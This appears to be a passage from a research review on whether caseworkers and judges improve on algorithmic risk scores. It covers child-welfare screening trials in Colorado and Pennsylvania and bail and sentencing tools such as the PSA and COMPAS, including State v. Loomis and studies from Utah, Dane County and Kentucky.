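The trial compares workers alone with workers who have the AI. It has no AI-alone group, because state law requires some allegations to be investigated regardless of the score and forbids investigating allegations that don't amount to abuse or neglect. Grimon and Mills therefore estimate what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. They start with the children whose teams had no score, and sort them by whether the team investigated and whether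 the child would have been investigated under the 30% rule.

| Team without the score | Rule based on the score | Estimated harm to the child |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | Investigate | What happened |
| Did not investigate | Do not investigate | What happened |
| Investigated | Do not investigate | What happened, as if the investigation had made no difference |
| Did not investigate | Investigate | What happened, minus an assumed benefit |

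The third row favours the AI, since some of those investigations presumably protected a child. In the fourth row the estimate is

harm = max(*y* − *R*, *H*),

where *y* is the harm that the child experienced, *R* is the assumed benefit of an investigation, and *H* is the lowest possible value, for a child with no relevant hospital visits. Nobody knows *R*, so the calculation runs through a range of values.

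For every value of *R* that the authors consider realistic, workers with the score did slightly better than even this generous estimate of how AI alone would do. But the difference is small enough to be due to chance, so the abstract's claim that the combination "would outperform algorithmic automation" is too confident about harm. A fairer reading is that removing the workers would have brought no clear benefit.

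The evidence is stronger on whom the county would have investigated. The score-based rule would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than workers chose on their own. There is no sign that this would have made those children safer, so the workers corrected the tool in this respect.

Grimon and Mills also considered a milder change, in which a high score would make an investigation compulsory. When teams could not see the score, children who scored 20 but were not investigated later had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When teams could see it, the figure was only 0.1. Children who went into foster care during the trial had harm about 0.46 standard deviations above that of other children. A compulsory rule might therefore help workers who cannot see scores, but workers who could see them had already found most of the children it would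 catch. The estimate is based on few children (*p* = 0.070), but if it holds elsewhere, Allegheny's default for high scores adds less than it appears to.

The findings on race need the most caution. Teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children with below-median scores than other children with similar scores. With the score, the gap nearly disappeared. But Black children made up only about 4% of the sample, and some of these comparisons include as few as 23 Black children. The reductions in health disparities between groups are not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result because of a problem with a statistical command. A county with a large Black population can't learn much from this trial about what a score would do there.

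### More placements in Northampton

In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) ran a randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score alongside the standard records for some cases. Access to the score increased foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. It also reduced later reports of maltreatment, and the researchers found no evidence that it widened racial disparities.

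In Northampton, the agency did more for children with high scores. In Colorado it did not, and the benefits came from better choices at every level of attention the county could give. The difference may be due to the task. The Colorado teams had to decide whether a particular allegation justified an investigation, and family history often isn't the deciding factor. A risk ranking is more directly useful to a supervisor with limited time who has to choose which cases to look at more closely.

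The placements are weak evidence that decisions got better. If Northampton's score predicts foster care placement, as the Allegheny and Colorado scores do, acting on a high score helps make the prediction come true. Suppose 100 children have the top score, and supervisors who could not see it would place 30 of them. If supervisors who see it place 36, the tool looks more accurate, even though nobody knows any more about how much danger those children were in. If a later version of the model were trained on these records, the extra placements would count as evidence that the high scores were right.

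The drop in later reports is therefore the more important result, because it does not follow automatically from the prediction. But a child in foster care no longer lives with the adults whom people had been reporting, so extra placements could reduce reports even if some of those children had been safe at home. Grimon and Mills also found that later reports are a noisy measure of children's welfare. In Colorado, reports from police fell by about an eighth and reports from educators rose slightly, but both changes could be due to chance. Hospital records for the Northampton children would be a better test, particularly for those whom supervisors placed in foster care because of the score.

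Even if many of the extra placements protected children in real danger, mistaken removals would still need to be weighed against needless investigations, and a mistaken removal harms a family far more.

### How workers talk about scores

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses an unusual source, transcripts of the meetings in which teams in Douglas County, Colorado, discussed 207 reports. The meetings took place soon after the county introduced a tool from the same Auckland centre. A random subset of the reports went to teams with access to the score. None of the researchers helped to develop the tool.

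The teams spent about 12 minutes on each report. They reviewed the family's history and the allegation and reached a view before looking at the score. If the score matched their view, they said so and moved on. The researchers never saw a team question a score that matched its view.

Scores in the middle of the scale did not help the teams decide whether to investigate. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me". The screen also showed what share of children with each score later went into foster care. This could have helped, but the teams discussed only the score.

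When a score contradicted their view, workers usually found reasons to discount it. They attributed high scores to old problems that the agency had already looked into, or to a parent's drinking, which they thought the tool weighted too heavily. They also pointed out information the tool could not take into account, for example that a child now lived with a different parent. In one case, a team decided not to investigate a neglect report that scored 19, and a worker listed signs that the child was getting food and soap.

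Several of these explanations were sound, because the tool did ignore the current allegation and the workers knew things that were not in its data. But they looked for flaws only when they disagreed with the score, and a team that does this will rarely discover its own mistakes. This habit resembles selective adherence, although the workers were defending an opinion about one case, and the transcripts do not show prejudice about a group.

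Eiermann and colleagues found two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had planned to take no action on a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a worker persuaded the others to reconsider, because nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a score of 20 led a team to alert colleagues who were already looking into the family. Both changes were towards more intervention. Across all the reports, the researchers found no association between the score and the decision.

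That last finding doesn't prove that the tool did nothing. Teams in the Colorado hospital trial also investigated high and low scorers at similar rates, and the children still seem to have done better. The transcripts are more direct evidence, since the researchers could see how rarely anyone changed their mind.

When teams saw the score may explain part of the difference. In the hospital trial, the team saw it before deliberating, so it could influence what people asked about. In Douglas County, the team saw it after forming an opinion. An early score could also bias the discussion. No study has compared the two orders, though an agency could do so at little cost.

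Two quantitative studies also found small effects. Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2025) ran the wider randomised trial in Douglas County. Workers who had the score became slightly more likely to investigate high-risk reports and spent about 5% less time on each report. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which was too small to show whether children were better off.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares morning and afternoon teams in a large western county, where a software accident let only the morning teams see risk scores. Access to the scores slightly reduced investigations of low-risk reports, but the effect faded over time. The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because the county did not label meetings as morning or afternoon before it introduced the tool. Vaithianathan helped develop the tool and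 may have had reason to hope for a larger effect.

### Can workers tell when a score is wrong?

A software fault in Allegheny created an accidental test of how screeners respond to incorrect risk scores. In the tool's first years, some database queries returned zeros by mistake, so the model missed parts of a family's history and screeners saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Chouldechova had also worked with the developers on evaluating the tool.

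The researchers first checked that screeners were paying attention to the tool. Before the county adopted it, 58% of the reports that would have received its high-risk flag were investigated. Afterwards that share rose to 71%, while the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%. The tool therefore changed which families the county investigated, though screeners and supervisors still dismissed about a third of the reports that carried the flag on screen.

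Some displayed scores were too high and others too low, and workers were better at catching the ones that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. The county investigated reports that should have been flagged as high-risk about equally often whatever score was displayed, even when that score was more than 12 points too low.

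Scores that were too high did more damage. When the software wrongly displayed the flag, the county still investigated 57% of the families, compared with 66% of all flagged families, which suggests workers noticed some of the errors. Some of the wrongly flagged families would have been investigated anyway because the new allegation was serious. Overestimates below the highest scores made little visible difference to what workers did.

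The study is good evidence that people don't always defer to a machine, but weaker evidence that they can spot a bad prediction. Its "correct" score is the one the tool would have shown without the fault, and that score can also be wrong about the child. Screeners could look up the records the software had missed, which helps them spot a miscalculated score but not a correctly calculated one that predicts wrongly.

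Screeners may also look more skilled than they were because some mismatches between the two scores arose when information about a case changed after the call, for instance when someone else became the suspected abuser. A screener who heard about that person on the phone would seem to have detected an error in the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes probably moved scores less than the zeros did.

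The screeners had also learned to read the raw records before there was a score, an advantage that may not last. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start the job with the tool in place would do as well. Cheng and Chouldechova (2022), in *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of senior staff who had screened calls before the tool arrived. That could mean that newer workers defer too much, or that senior workers are too stubborn. Either way, a county that relies on its staff to catch the tool's faults will need to keep teaching them to work without the score.

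Workers might also make better decisions if they understood the tool, since it is hard to tell when a score is wrong without knowing how it was produced. Kawakami and colleagues found that Allegheny's screeners did not know which data went into a score or how the model weighted them. Some reran the tool with slightly different details to see what would happen.

### Biased records

Critics' first objection is that these tools are trained on records of whom people reported and whom the agency removed, both of which depend on race and poverty as well as on danger to children. Virginia Eubanks argued in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that Allegheny's tool in effect profiles the poor. The tool's data include addiction treatment that a parent gets through a public programme but not treatment that a parent pays for at a private clinic.

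Some studies that are otherwise favourable to the tools provide evidence for this worry. The Colorado study estimated that a score-based rule would have increased investigations of Hispanic and low-income children. In Allegheny, Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates of Black and white children, compared with 9 points under the workers' actual decisions.

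Putnam-Hornstein, one of the developers, conceded in the Center for Health Journalism's *Can big data help prevent child abuse and neglect?* that the data are biased, but said that human decisions are biased too and that technology could help to find and correct the bias. The Colorado model leaves out race, ethnicity and disability, although a family's history with the agency can carry some of the same information. A better defence is that children with higher scores in Colorado also had more worrying hospital visits, across the racial, ethnic and income groups that Grimon and Mills examined, so the score reflects more than the agency's own habits. It could still overstate the risk for a poor family compared with a richer one whose children are in equal danger.

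The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' main reply is that the tool has narrowed racial gaps. It cites Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2023), who estimated that the tool cut the Black–white gap in investigation rates for the highest-risk reports from 10.6 percentage points to 1.8. Two of those three authors led the tool's development. The study compares the years before and after the tool arrived, using reports that the tool did not affect as a control, so any other change that affected only one group of reports could distort the result.

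This finding can be reconciled with Hao-Fei Cheng's result, because an algorithm can be worse on its own than the workers who use it, and those workers can still be fairer with it than they were without it. If both studies are right, the workers are responsible for much of what the county credits to the tool.

Other parts of the county's defence are weaker. The department reports that before the tool was introduced, screeners investigated almost half of the lowest-risk cases and dismissed one in four of the highest-risk ones. But "risk" here means the tool's own score, so these figures largely show that screeners' decisions differed from scores they did not have. An independent measure would be more persuasive. The county's 2019 evaluation had mixed findings on accuracy, including a possible slight decrease on one measure.

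The department also points out that dropping the tool would not leave an agency with unbiased judgement. Most US states use checklists that workers fill in by hand and that can include subjective items. In a California comparison, 75% of the children whom a predictive model ranked in the top 7% for risk later went into foster care, compared with 50% of an equally large group ranked highest by the state's checklist. The department's point about the alternatives is fair, although the comparison again relies heavily on foster care placement. FREOPP, an American think tank that supports predictive tools, adds that agencies already hold the data they need but cannot use it quickly and consistently enough.

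Oregon stopped using a similar hotline tool in 2022 amid concerns about racial bias and moved to a structured checklist. California's Department of Social Services abandoned its plans for a predictive tool, partly because of racial equity concerns. These decisions show how much the tools depend on political trust, but they are not evidence of whether children in Oregon were better or worse off, because nobody ran a trial there.

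### Scores that families cannot see

New York City uses a score at a later stage. Its child protection agency scores families already under investigation and uses the results to choose cases for an additional internal review. The human in the loop is a reviewer who checks colleagues' work. An unneeded review burdens a family less than an unneeded investigation, but it can still bring more questions and visits to a household that had no say in the review.

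In Allegheny, families and their lawyers are not allowed to know the scores. When the Associated Press investigated the tool in 2022, it could not identify any family that the tool had flagged for a mandatory investigation, because family court hearings are closed and the records are sealed. In Colorado, the list of information that the model could use is public, but an agreement between the designers and the county keeps private which items it actually uses.

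The county replies that the score affects only whether to investigate. Investigators and caseworkers never see it, so it is not part of the case for removing a child, and a parent in court has nothing to rebut. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that an algorithm takes children away, but a weaker one for a family that should never have been investigated. An investigation can be frightening and intrusive even when it finds nothing, and the family can't point out that a record is out of date or belongs to somebody else if it doesn't know that the record raised its score.

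The secrecy also removes a check that might help the agency. Parents know their own histories better than any screener does. During the software fault, families falsely flagged as high-risk had the most reason to notice the mistake, but none of them could see the score. Outsiders know about the fault only because the county chose to disclose it. Stapleton and colleagues held discussion groups with 35 parents, lawyers, social workers and others, who wanted affected families to have more say in how agencies use these tools. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services considers many of the groups' concerns unjustified and notes that participants had not seen the evidence on racial gaps.

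## Do judges improve on the risk scores they are given?

As a group, judges probably don't improve on the risk scores they see, though some individual judges do. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that 90% of bail judges in a large American city predicted worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% predicted better. In a randomised trial in Wisconsin by Ben-Michael and colleagues, however, the judge's decisions were better than the tool's would have been. Both findings can be true because the first study compared judges and algorithm at the same release rate, while the Wisconsin study evaluated the tool at its own, harsher threshold.

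### From nine facts to a recommendation

Soon after an arrest, an American judge usually decides whether to release the defendant on a promise to return to court, require money first (cash bail), or keep the defendant in jail. In dozens of places, the judge receives a Public Safety Assessment (PSA). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid researchers to develop it (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026, *Triage Score*).

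The PSA has nine inputs: the defendant's age and eight facts about charges and criminal history, such as earlier convictions and missed court dates. It doesn't use race or gender. It produces separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent offence.

The weights are public, and a clerk could calculate the score by hand. On the scale for missing court, a defendant gets one point for a pending charge, one for any earlier conviction, and one for a missed court date more than two years ago. One missed date in the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four. Someone with a pending charge, a conviction and one recent missed date has four of a possible seven points, which converts to a score of 4.

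Each jurisdiction then writes its own Decision Making Framework, which turns the scores into a recommendation on release, bail and monitoring. The scores mean the same everywhere, but the framework reflects local resources and how much risk local officials will accept. For defendants with identical scores, one county could recommend release and another cash bail. Data alone can't settle which county is right, because the choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is.

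COMPAS, the other well-known American tool, is made by Equivant, a private company that discloses little about how it works. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that COMPAS can draw on hundreds of inputs, but researchers who tried to reconstruct it found something close to a simple weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that most risk tools in use rely on old statistical methods. They could identify only one criminal justice agency, Pennsylvania's parole board, that used a more advanced machine learning model.

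None of these tools predicts very well. In a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, the chance that a tool ranked a defendant who later got into trouble as riskier than one who did not ranged from 64% to 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) describes an earlier experiment by Dressel and Farid in which 400 online participants read short descriptions of real defendants and predicted who would reoffend within two years. They were right 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The 2020 paper reproduced this small gap but found that algorithms were more accurate than people in other datasets.

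A judge could therefore do better than the tool. The judge may know about a threat to a witness, or that the defendant has just found a place in a treatment programme. But judges also notice things that predict little, such as a defendant's manner, and they get tired. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, whether judges improve on the tool depends on which matters more, the useful information that only the judge has or the noise that comes with it.

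### What State v. Loomis allowed

The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of COMPAS scores in sentencing in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included COMPAS scores that rated him at high risk of reoffending. The trial judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis argued on appeal that he could not challenge a score whose formula was a trade secret, that using group statistics denied him an individualized sentence, and that the tool should not have taken his sex into account.

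The court upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider a COMPAS score, for example when deciding whether a low-risk offender could avoid prison or what supervision someone needs. But a judge may not use the score to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. The court also required pre-sentence reports with COMPAS scores to carry these warnings:

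- The company treats the formula as a trade secret and doesn't disclose how it weighs the factors.
- The scores rest on data about groups and cannot identify a particular individual as high-risk.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a study to check it against Wisconsin's population.
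- The developers designed it for corrections officials to use in decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, rather than for sentencing.

These warnings tell a judge to be careful without explaining how. A judge who reads that the scores may be too high for minority offenders does not learn by how much, and so cannot correct for it. One judge might ignore the score, while another might use it as before.

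The requirement for independent reasons is stricter than Virginia's 2025 law, which requires only that a human be involved and make the decision. It is still easy to satisfy, because the defendant's record can often be cited to justify a prison sentence and is also a large part of what the score measures. A judge can therefore follow the score in every case and truthfully give other reasons.

### Eight in ten release recommendations rejected

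The Wisconsin court relied on judges to weigh a score against everything else they know. Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial in four Utah counties that shows how willing judges are to go against a tool. A judge there makes the first decision on bail from an electronic file, without a hearing. The file contains the charges and a sworn statement, usually a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, and the judge can search for a criminal record online. For a random half of defendants, the file also contained the PSA. The dataset has 9,855 cases.

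| PSA's recommendation and judge's decision | Share of cases, PSA hidden | New arrest within two years | Share of cases, PSA shown | New arrest within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, judge released | 13.3% | 9.8% | 18.0% | 11.8% |
| Release recommended, judge set cash bail | 52.7% | 14.0% | 46.1% | 14.8% |
| Release not recommended, judge released | 5.0% | 17.4% | 5.6% | 15.9% |
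| Release not recommended, judge set cash bail | 29.0% | 23.1% | 30.3% | 23.9% |

("Released" here means that the judge did not require cash bail. Some of these defendants stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold.)

When judges could not see the PSA, it would have recommended release in 66.0% of cases, and they set cash bail in about 80% of those (52.7% of all cases in that group). When they could see it, it recommended release in 64.1% of cases, and they set cash bail in about 72% of those (46.1% of all cases in that group). Seeing the recommendation changed some decisions, but judges still rejected most recommendations for release. When the PSA did not recommend release, judges disagreed with it much less often, releasing about 15% of people whether or not they saw it.

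The 72% rejection rate doesn't show whether the judges were too harsh or the tool was too lenient. Of the people the judges held to cash bail against the hidden recommendation, 14.0% had a new arrest, compared with 9.8% of those whom both judge and tool would release. This suggests that the judges had noticed some sign of higher risk, but it doesn't show that cash bail was the right decision for these defendants, because the 14.0% was measured after a judge had set bail. Some of them spent time in jail, where the study's definition rules out a new arrest, and nobody knows how many would have had one if the judge had released them without bail.

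Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that lenders face it too, because they never learn whether the applicants they refused would have repaid.

Bail is harder still, because it can change what a defendant does. Imai and colleagues divide defendants into four types:

- Safe: no new arrest whether or not the judge sets cash bail.
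- Preventable: a new arrest only if the judge releases them without bail.
- Hopeless: a new arrest either way.
- Backlash: a new arrest only if the judge sets cash bail, perhaps because a few weeks in jail cost them a job.

Cash bail prevents an arrest only among defendants who would be arrested if released without bail but not if bail were set. A conventional risk score predicts only what would happen on release, so it rates these defendants as high-risk along with those who would be arrested even if bail were set. A judge who sets bail for everyone with a high score will therefore set it for many people whose arrest it doesn't prevent.

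### Did the score help Utah's judges?

Random assignment lets us compare judges with and without the PSA despite the missing outcomes, using the method of Ben-Michael and colleagues from the first section. From the figures in the table, we can roughly estimate that for every 1,000 defendants, judges who saw the PSA released about 45 more people who were not arrested again and about 8 more who were. On these numbers, the PSA improved decisions if a new arrest after release is less than about five times as bad as unnecessary cash bail.

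People could reasonably put the ratio above five if they care mainly about public safety, or far below five if they have seen how a week in jail affects a family. The calculation also counts every new arrest after release as one that bail would have prevented. If some of those eight people were the "hopeless" type, the case for the PSA is stronger than it looks.

Imai and colleagues try to take all four types into account. To do so, they must also assume that their data include everything relevant that influenced the judge. This is more believable in Utah than in most courts because there was no hearing, and the researchers obtained the files, including the officers' statements, which they analysed with a language model. A judge might still have remembered a defendant from an earlier case, and the files would not show that.

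In this analysis, which way of deciding is better depends on one's values. The more harm one thinks cash bail does in itself, the better decisions made with the PSA look, mainly because judges who saw it set bail less often. Counting regret over unnecessary bail also makes the PSA look better at first. The advantage levels off as regret is given more weight, because the analysis also counts regret over releasing someone whom bail would have stopped.

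Any benefit from the PSA in Utah came largely from making judges more lenient. About 16% of the extra releases ended in a new arrest, close to the rate for all defendants in the trial. This comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the score helped judges pick out unusually safe people. A chief judge might have achieved much the same by asking colleagues to set cash bail less often.

### Nine judges in ten

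Angelova and colleagues ask whether judges using an algorithm do better than the algorithm alone. They used 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in an unnamed mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had developed its own tool, similar to the PSA, which recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest risk of a new arrest. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

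A judge may override a tool because she wants to release more or fewer defendants, even if she agrees with its ranking, or because she thinks it has ranked this defendant wrongly. Only the second reason is a disagreement about prediction. To isolate it, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 85% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the city had instead released the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

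The difficulty is that some of those low-scoring defendants were in jail, so their behaviour on release is unknown. The researchers estimated it in several steps:

1. They took all defendants with scores below a given cut-off.
2. For each of the 62 judges, they calculated what share of this group the judge released, and how many of the released missed court or had a new arrest. Because cases reach judges almost at random within a shift, each judge sees a similar mix of people.
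3. They plotted the judges on a graph, fitted a line and extended it to a release rate of 100%. The value there estimates how often the whole group would miss court or have a new arrest if nobody were detained.
4. They repeated this for other cut-offs, so that every judge had an algorithmic counterpart with the same release rate.
5. They corrected for chance, since a judge with few cases can look good or bad by luck.

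The extension in the third step is fairly short, because many judges already released nearly everyone with a low score. Without the near-random assignment of cases, the same records would be compatible with anything from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

On average, judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm at the same release rate. About 69% of judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, although the margin of error on that figure is wide. Of the people the judges released, 15.9% missed court or had a new arrest. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everybody. Since the judges released 83% of defendants, these figures imply that only about 9% of the people they detained would have missed court or had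 a new arrest if released. That number is rough, but it suggests that the judges tended to detain lower-risk people.

Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the 2025 *Review of Economic Studies* version of their paper. Green and Chen's laboratory experiments also found that lay people who took the judge's role and were given a risk score predicted worse than the score alone.

### What the better judges did differently

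The skilled minority of judges overrode the algorithm about as often as other judges, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Years of experience, a law degree and a background as a prosecutor made no detectable difference to whether a judge was in the skilled group, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in it.

The judges differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the less skilled judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the more skilled judges gave more to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. The less skilled judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release was accused of a serious violent crime. They became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, and their predictions did not improve.

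The judges' apparent lack of skill probably doesn't just reflect different values. The results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offences, as a judge might who cared little about missed court dates, and when they weighted offences by their cost to society. The judges who predicted better also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants who posed the same risk, which suggests that the others weren't giving up accuracy to treat racial groups more equally. The law in this city also allowed judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, so they had few other legitimate goals that the analysis could have missed.

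All of these judges had the algorithm, so the study does not show whether it helped them. They might have done even worse without it. Release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention, so the judges were paying attention to it.

### A Wisconsin judge beats the tool

In the trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges saw the PSA in a random half of cases and decided the other half without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the full trial. At a hearing soon after arrest, the judge either released the defendant on a signature or required cash bail.

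Seeing the PSA raised the judge's agreement with it from about 70% of cases to about 75%. It did not detectably change the judge's error rate, whether the outcome measured was a missed court date, a new arrest or a new violent arrest. Together, these results suggest that following the tool's advice helped in some cases and hurt in others.

The PSA alone would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did, particularly for non-white defendants. Whether that makes it worse overall depends again on how bad each error is relative to the other. For new violent arrests, the judge was clearly better unless missing one is more than about three times as bad as unnecessary cash bail. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. At all other ratios between 0.01 and 100, neither was clearly better.

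The researchers also asked Llama 3, an open language model from 2024, to decide using the PSA's inputs. It too was harsher than the judge. This is weak evidence of what a current model would do, especially one given the whole file.

### How both findings can be true

The PSA was more lenient than the judges in Utah but harsher than the judge in Dane County, where it recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases and the judge set it in about 25%. A method that sets bail more often will tend to set it for more harmless people, even if it ranks defendants better. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendation as the county had written it, while Angelova and colleagues first adjusted the algorithm to match each judge's release rate.

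The two methods can reach opposite results for the same judge and tool. Suppose that 25 of 100 defendants would be arrested again if released without bail.

| Who decides | Cash bail set | Unnecessary bail | New arrests missed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 25 | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Tool, at the judge's rate | 25 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Tool, at the county's threshold | 36 | 23 | 12 | 35 |

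The tool predicts better than the judge, as the second row shows. But if the county let the tool decide at the official threshold (third row), it would make more errors than the judge. Those errors would still do less harm in total than the judge's if a missed arrest is more than 1.75 times as bad as unnecessary bail.

The two teams also define mistakes differently. In the Dane County study, requiring cash bail from a harmless person is a mistake, even if that person pays and goes home the same day. The mid-Atlantic study counts anyone who pays bail as released, so its definition depends on who stays in jail. The first definition is useful for finding out whether judges require money unnecessarily, and the second for finding out whether the jail holds the right people.

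The judges' working conditions may also matter. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges usually decided from a written report before the video hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. They typically asked the defendant no questions, and the prosecutor was almost never there. Judges who work like this have little chance to learn anything beyond the information the tool uses. If the Dane County hearings gave the judge more information, that could explain some of the difference, though no study has tested this.

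Finally, the amount of missing information varies. The outcomes that nobody can see are those of people whom the judge held to bail and the tool would have released. D'Amour shows that, in the simplest case, the uncertainty about how the tool would do alone is

width of range = (1 + *ℓ*) × share of cases where the judge sets bail and the tool would not,

where *ℓ* is the cost of unnecessary bail relative to a missed arrest. With equal costs, this gives a range about 19 percentage points wide for Dane County, where only 9.4% of cases fall into that group. In Utah the share is 52.7% and the range would be over 100 points wide, which is useless. (Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow their range by combining both halves of the trial.) This is why the Utah researchers needed to assume that they had seen everything that influenced the judge.

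The mid-Atlantic study provides better evidence on whether judges can predict, because it separates skill from strictness and covers many more judges and cases. The Dane County trial better shows what would have happened if that county had let its tool make the decisions. Anyone who wants to replace judges with a score because of the mid-Atlantic study would first have to choose a threshold, and the Dane County trial shows that a poor choice could cancel the gain.

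### Someone else to blame

A recommendation may also influence judges without giving them new information. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a change in Kentucky that makes it possible to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the risk information. Judges there could already see whether a tool rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 the state added a recommendation against money bail for defendants rated low or moderate risk, without changing the ratings.

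Lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants then rose by about 50% relative to those for high-risk defendants. Part of that rise occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the rating, which some had been ignoring. Albright estimated how often judges had used the rating before the policy by looking at the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the rating changes but the recommendation does not. They seem to have used it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% for defendants just below the high-risk line.

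The effect also appeared in cases where the tool gave judges no new information. Any judge could see that the risk was low for people who faced only misdemeanour charges and had no earlier convictions, missed court dates or other risk factors. The share of lenient decisions for this group still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a judge releases someone who then commits a serious crime, the public will blame the judge, but if the state's tool recommended release, some of the blame goes to whoever designed it. The data are consistent with this explanation but do not establish the judges' motives. Judges may also have read the recommendation as an instruction from a higher authority.

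If Albright is right, recommendations can both help and hinder human oversight. Judges are under more pressure to detain than to release, because a crime by someone on release makes the news and a needless week in jail rarely does. A lenient recommendation can shield a judge who already favors release from blame. A harsh one would also shield a judge who detains, and a judge who doubted it would have to take the risk of release alone. Judges are responsible for the decision, but this would give them a reason to defer to the tool.

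Megan Stevenson, who had studied the same Kentucky policy earlier, found that it only slightly increased the number of people who actually got out of jail, and that judges drifted back towards their old habits. Her findings help reconcile Albright's large effect with Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Sentencing has more than one aim

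The law may require judges to consider only risk at a bail hearing. At sentencing they must also consider punishment, deterrence and how much blame the offender deserves, so a sentence that departs from the risk score may be a deliberate choice rather than a bad prediction.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) studies Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but often departed from the recommendations, and they were especially lenient towards young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so a tool that predicts reoffending will classify them as high-risk, but many judges think a 19-year-old deserves a lighter sentence than a 40-year-old for the same crime. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable fall in imprisonment or reoffending.

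Leniency towards the young would count as poor prediction by the standard of Angelova and colleagues, but in ordinary sentencing practice it is mercy towards people who are less mature. The tool's designers could reasonably argue that judges who want to be merciful should say so, rather than treat a high score as mistaken. Judges would then have to record why they departed from the recommendation. Without such records, nobody can tell whether a judge disagreed with the prediction or accepted it and gave a light sentence anyway.

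### What courts could change

Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching judges what the skilled minority does, and constraining the weakest judges where teaching fails. Skill seems to last. Judges who did well relative to the algorithm in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the skilled ones reliably, so a court that used them to restrict a particular judge's discretion would often pick the wrong one. Training carries less risk and, based on the survey, could start with having judges ask what a defendant can afford before they set money bail.

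A court could also show the tool's output more selectively. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that a judge in Dane County should see the PSA only when its scores for missing court and for a new arrest were both fairly high and it flagged a risk of violence. The gain was tiny, about one fewer error per hundred cases. Another option, suggested by Albright's work, is to give judges the prediction without the recommendation. Judges could then no longer defend a decision by pointing to a recommendation, which could be good or bad.

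Canada is considering its own rules. The Law Commission of Ontario published a background paper on these tools, *AI and the Assessment of Risk in Bail, Sentencing and Recidivism*, in 2025 and its final report in October 2026. The commission's *Project Overview* describes the project as the first comprehensive study of AI in Canada's criminal justice system and says the final report makes 29 recommendations.

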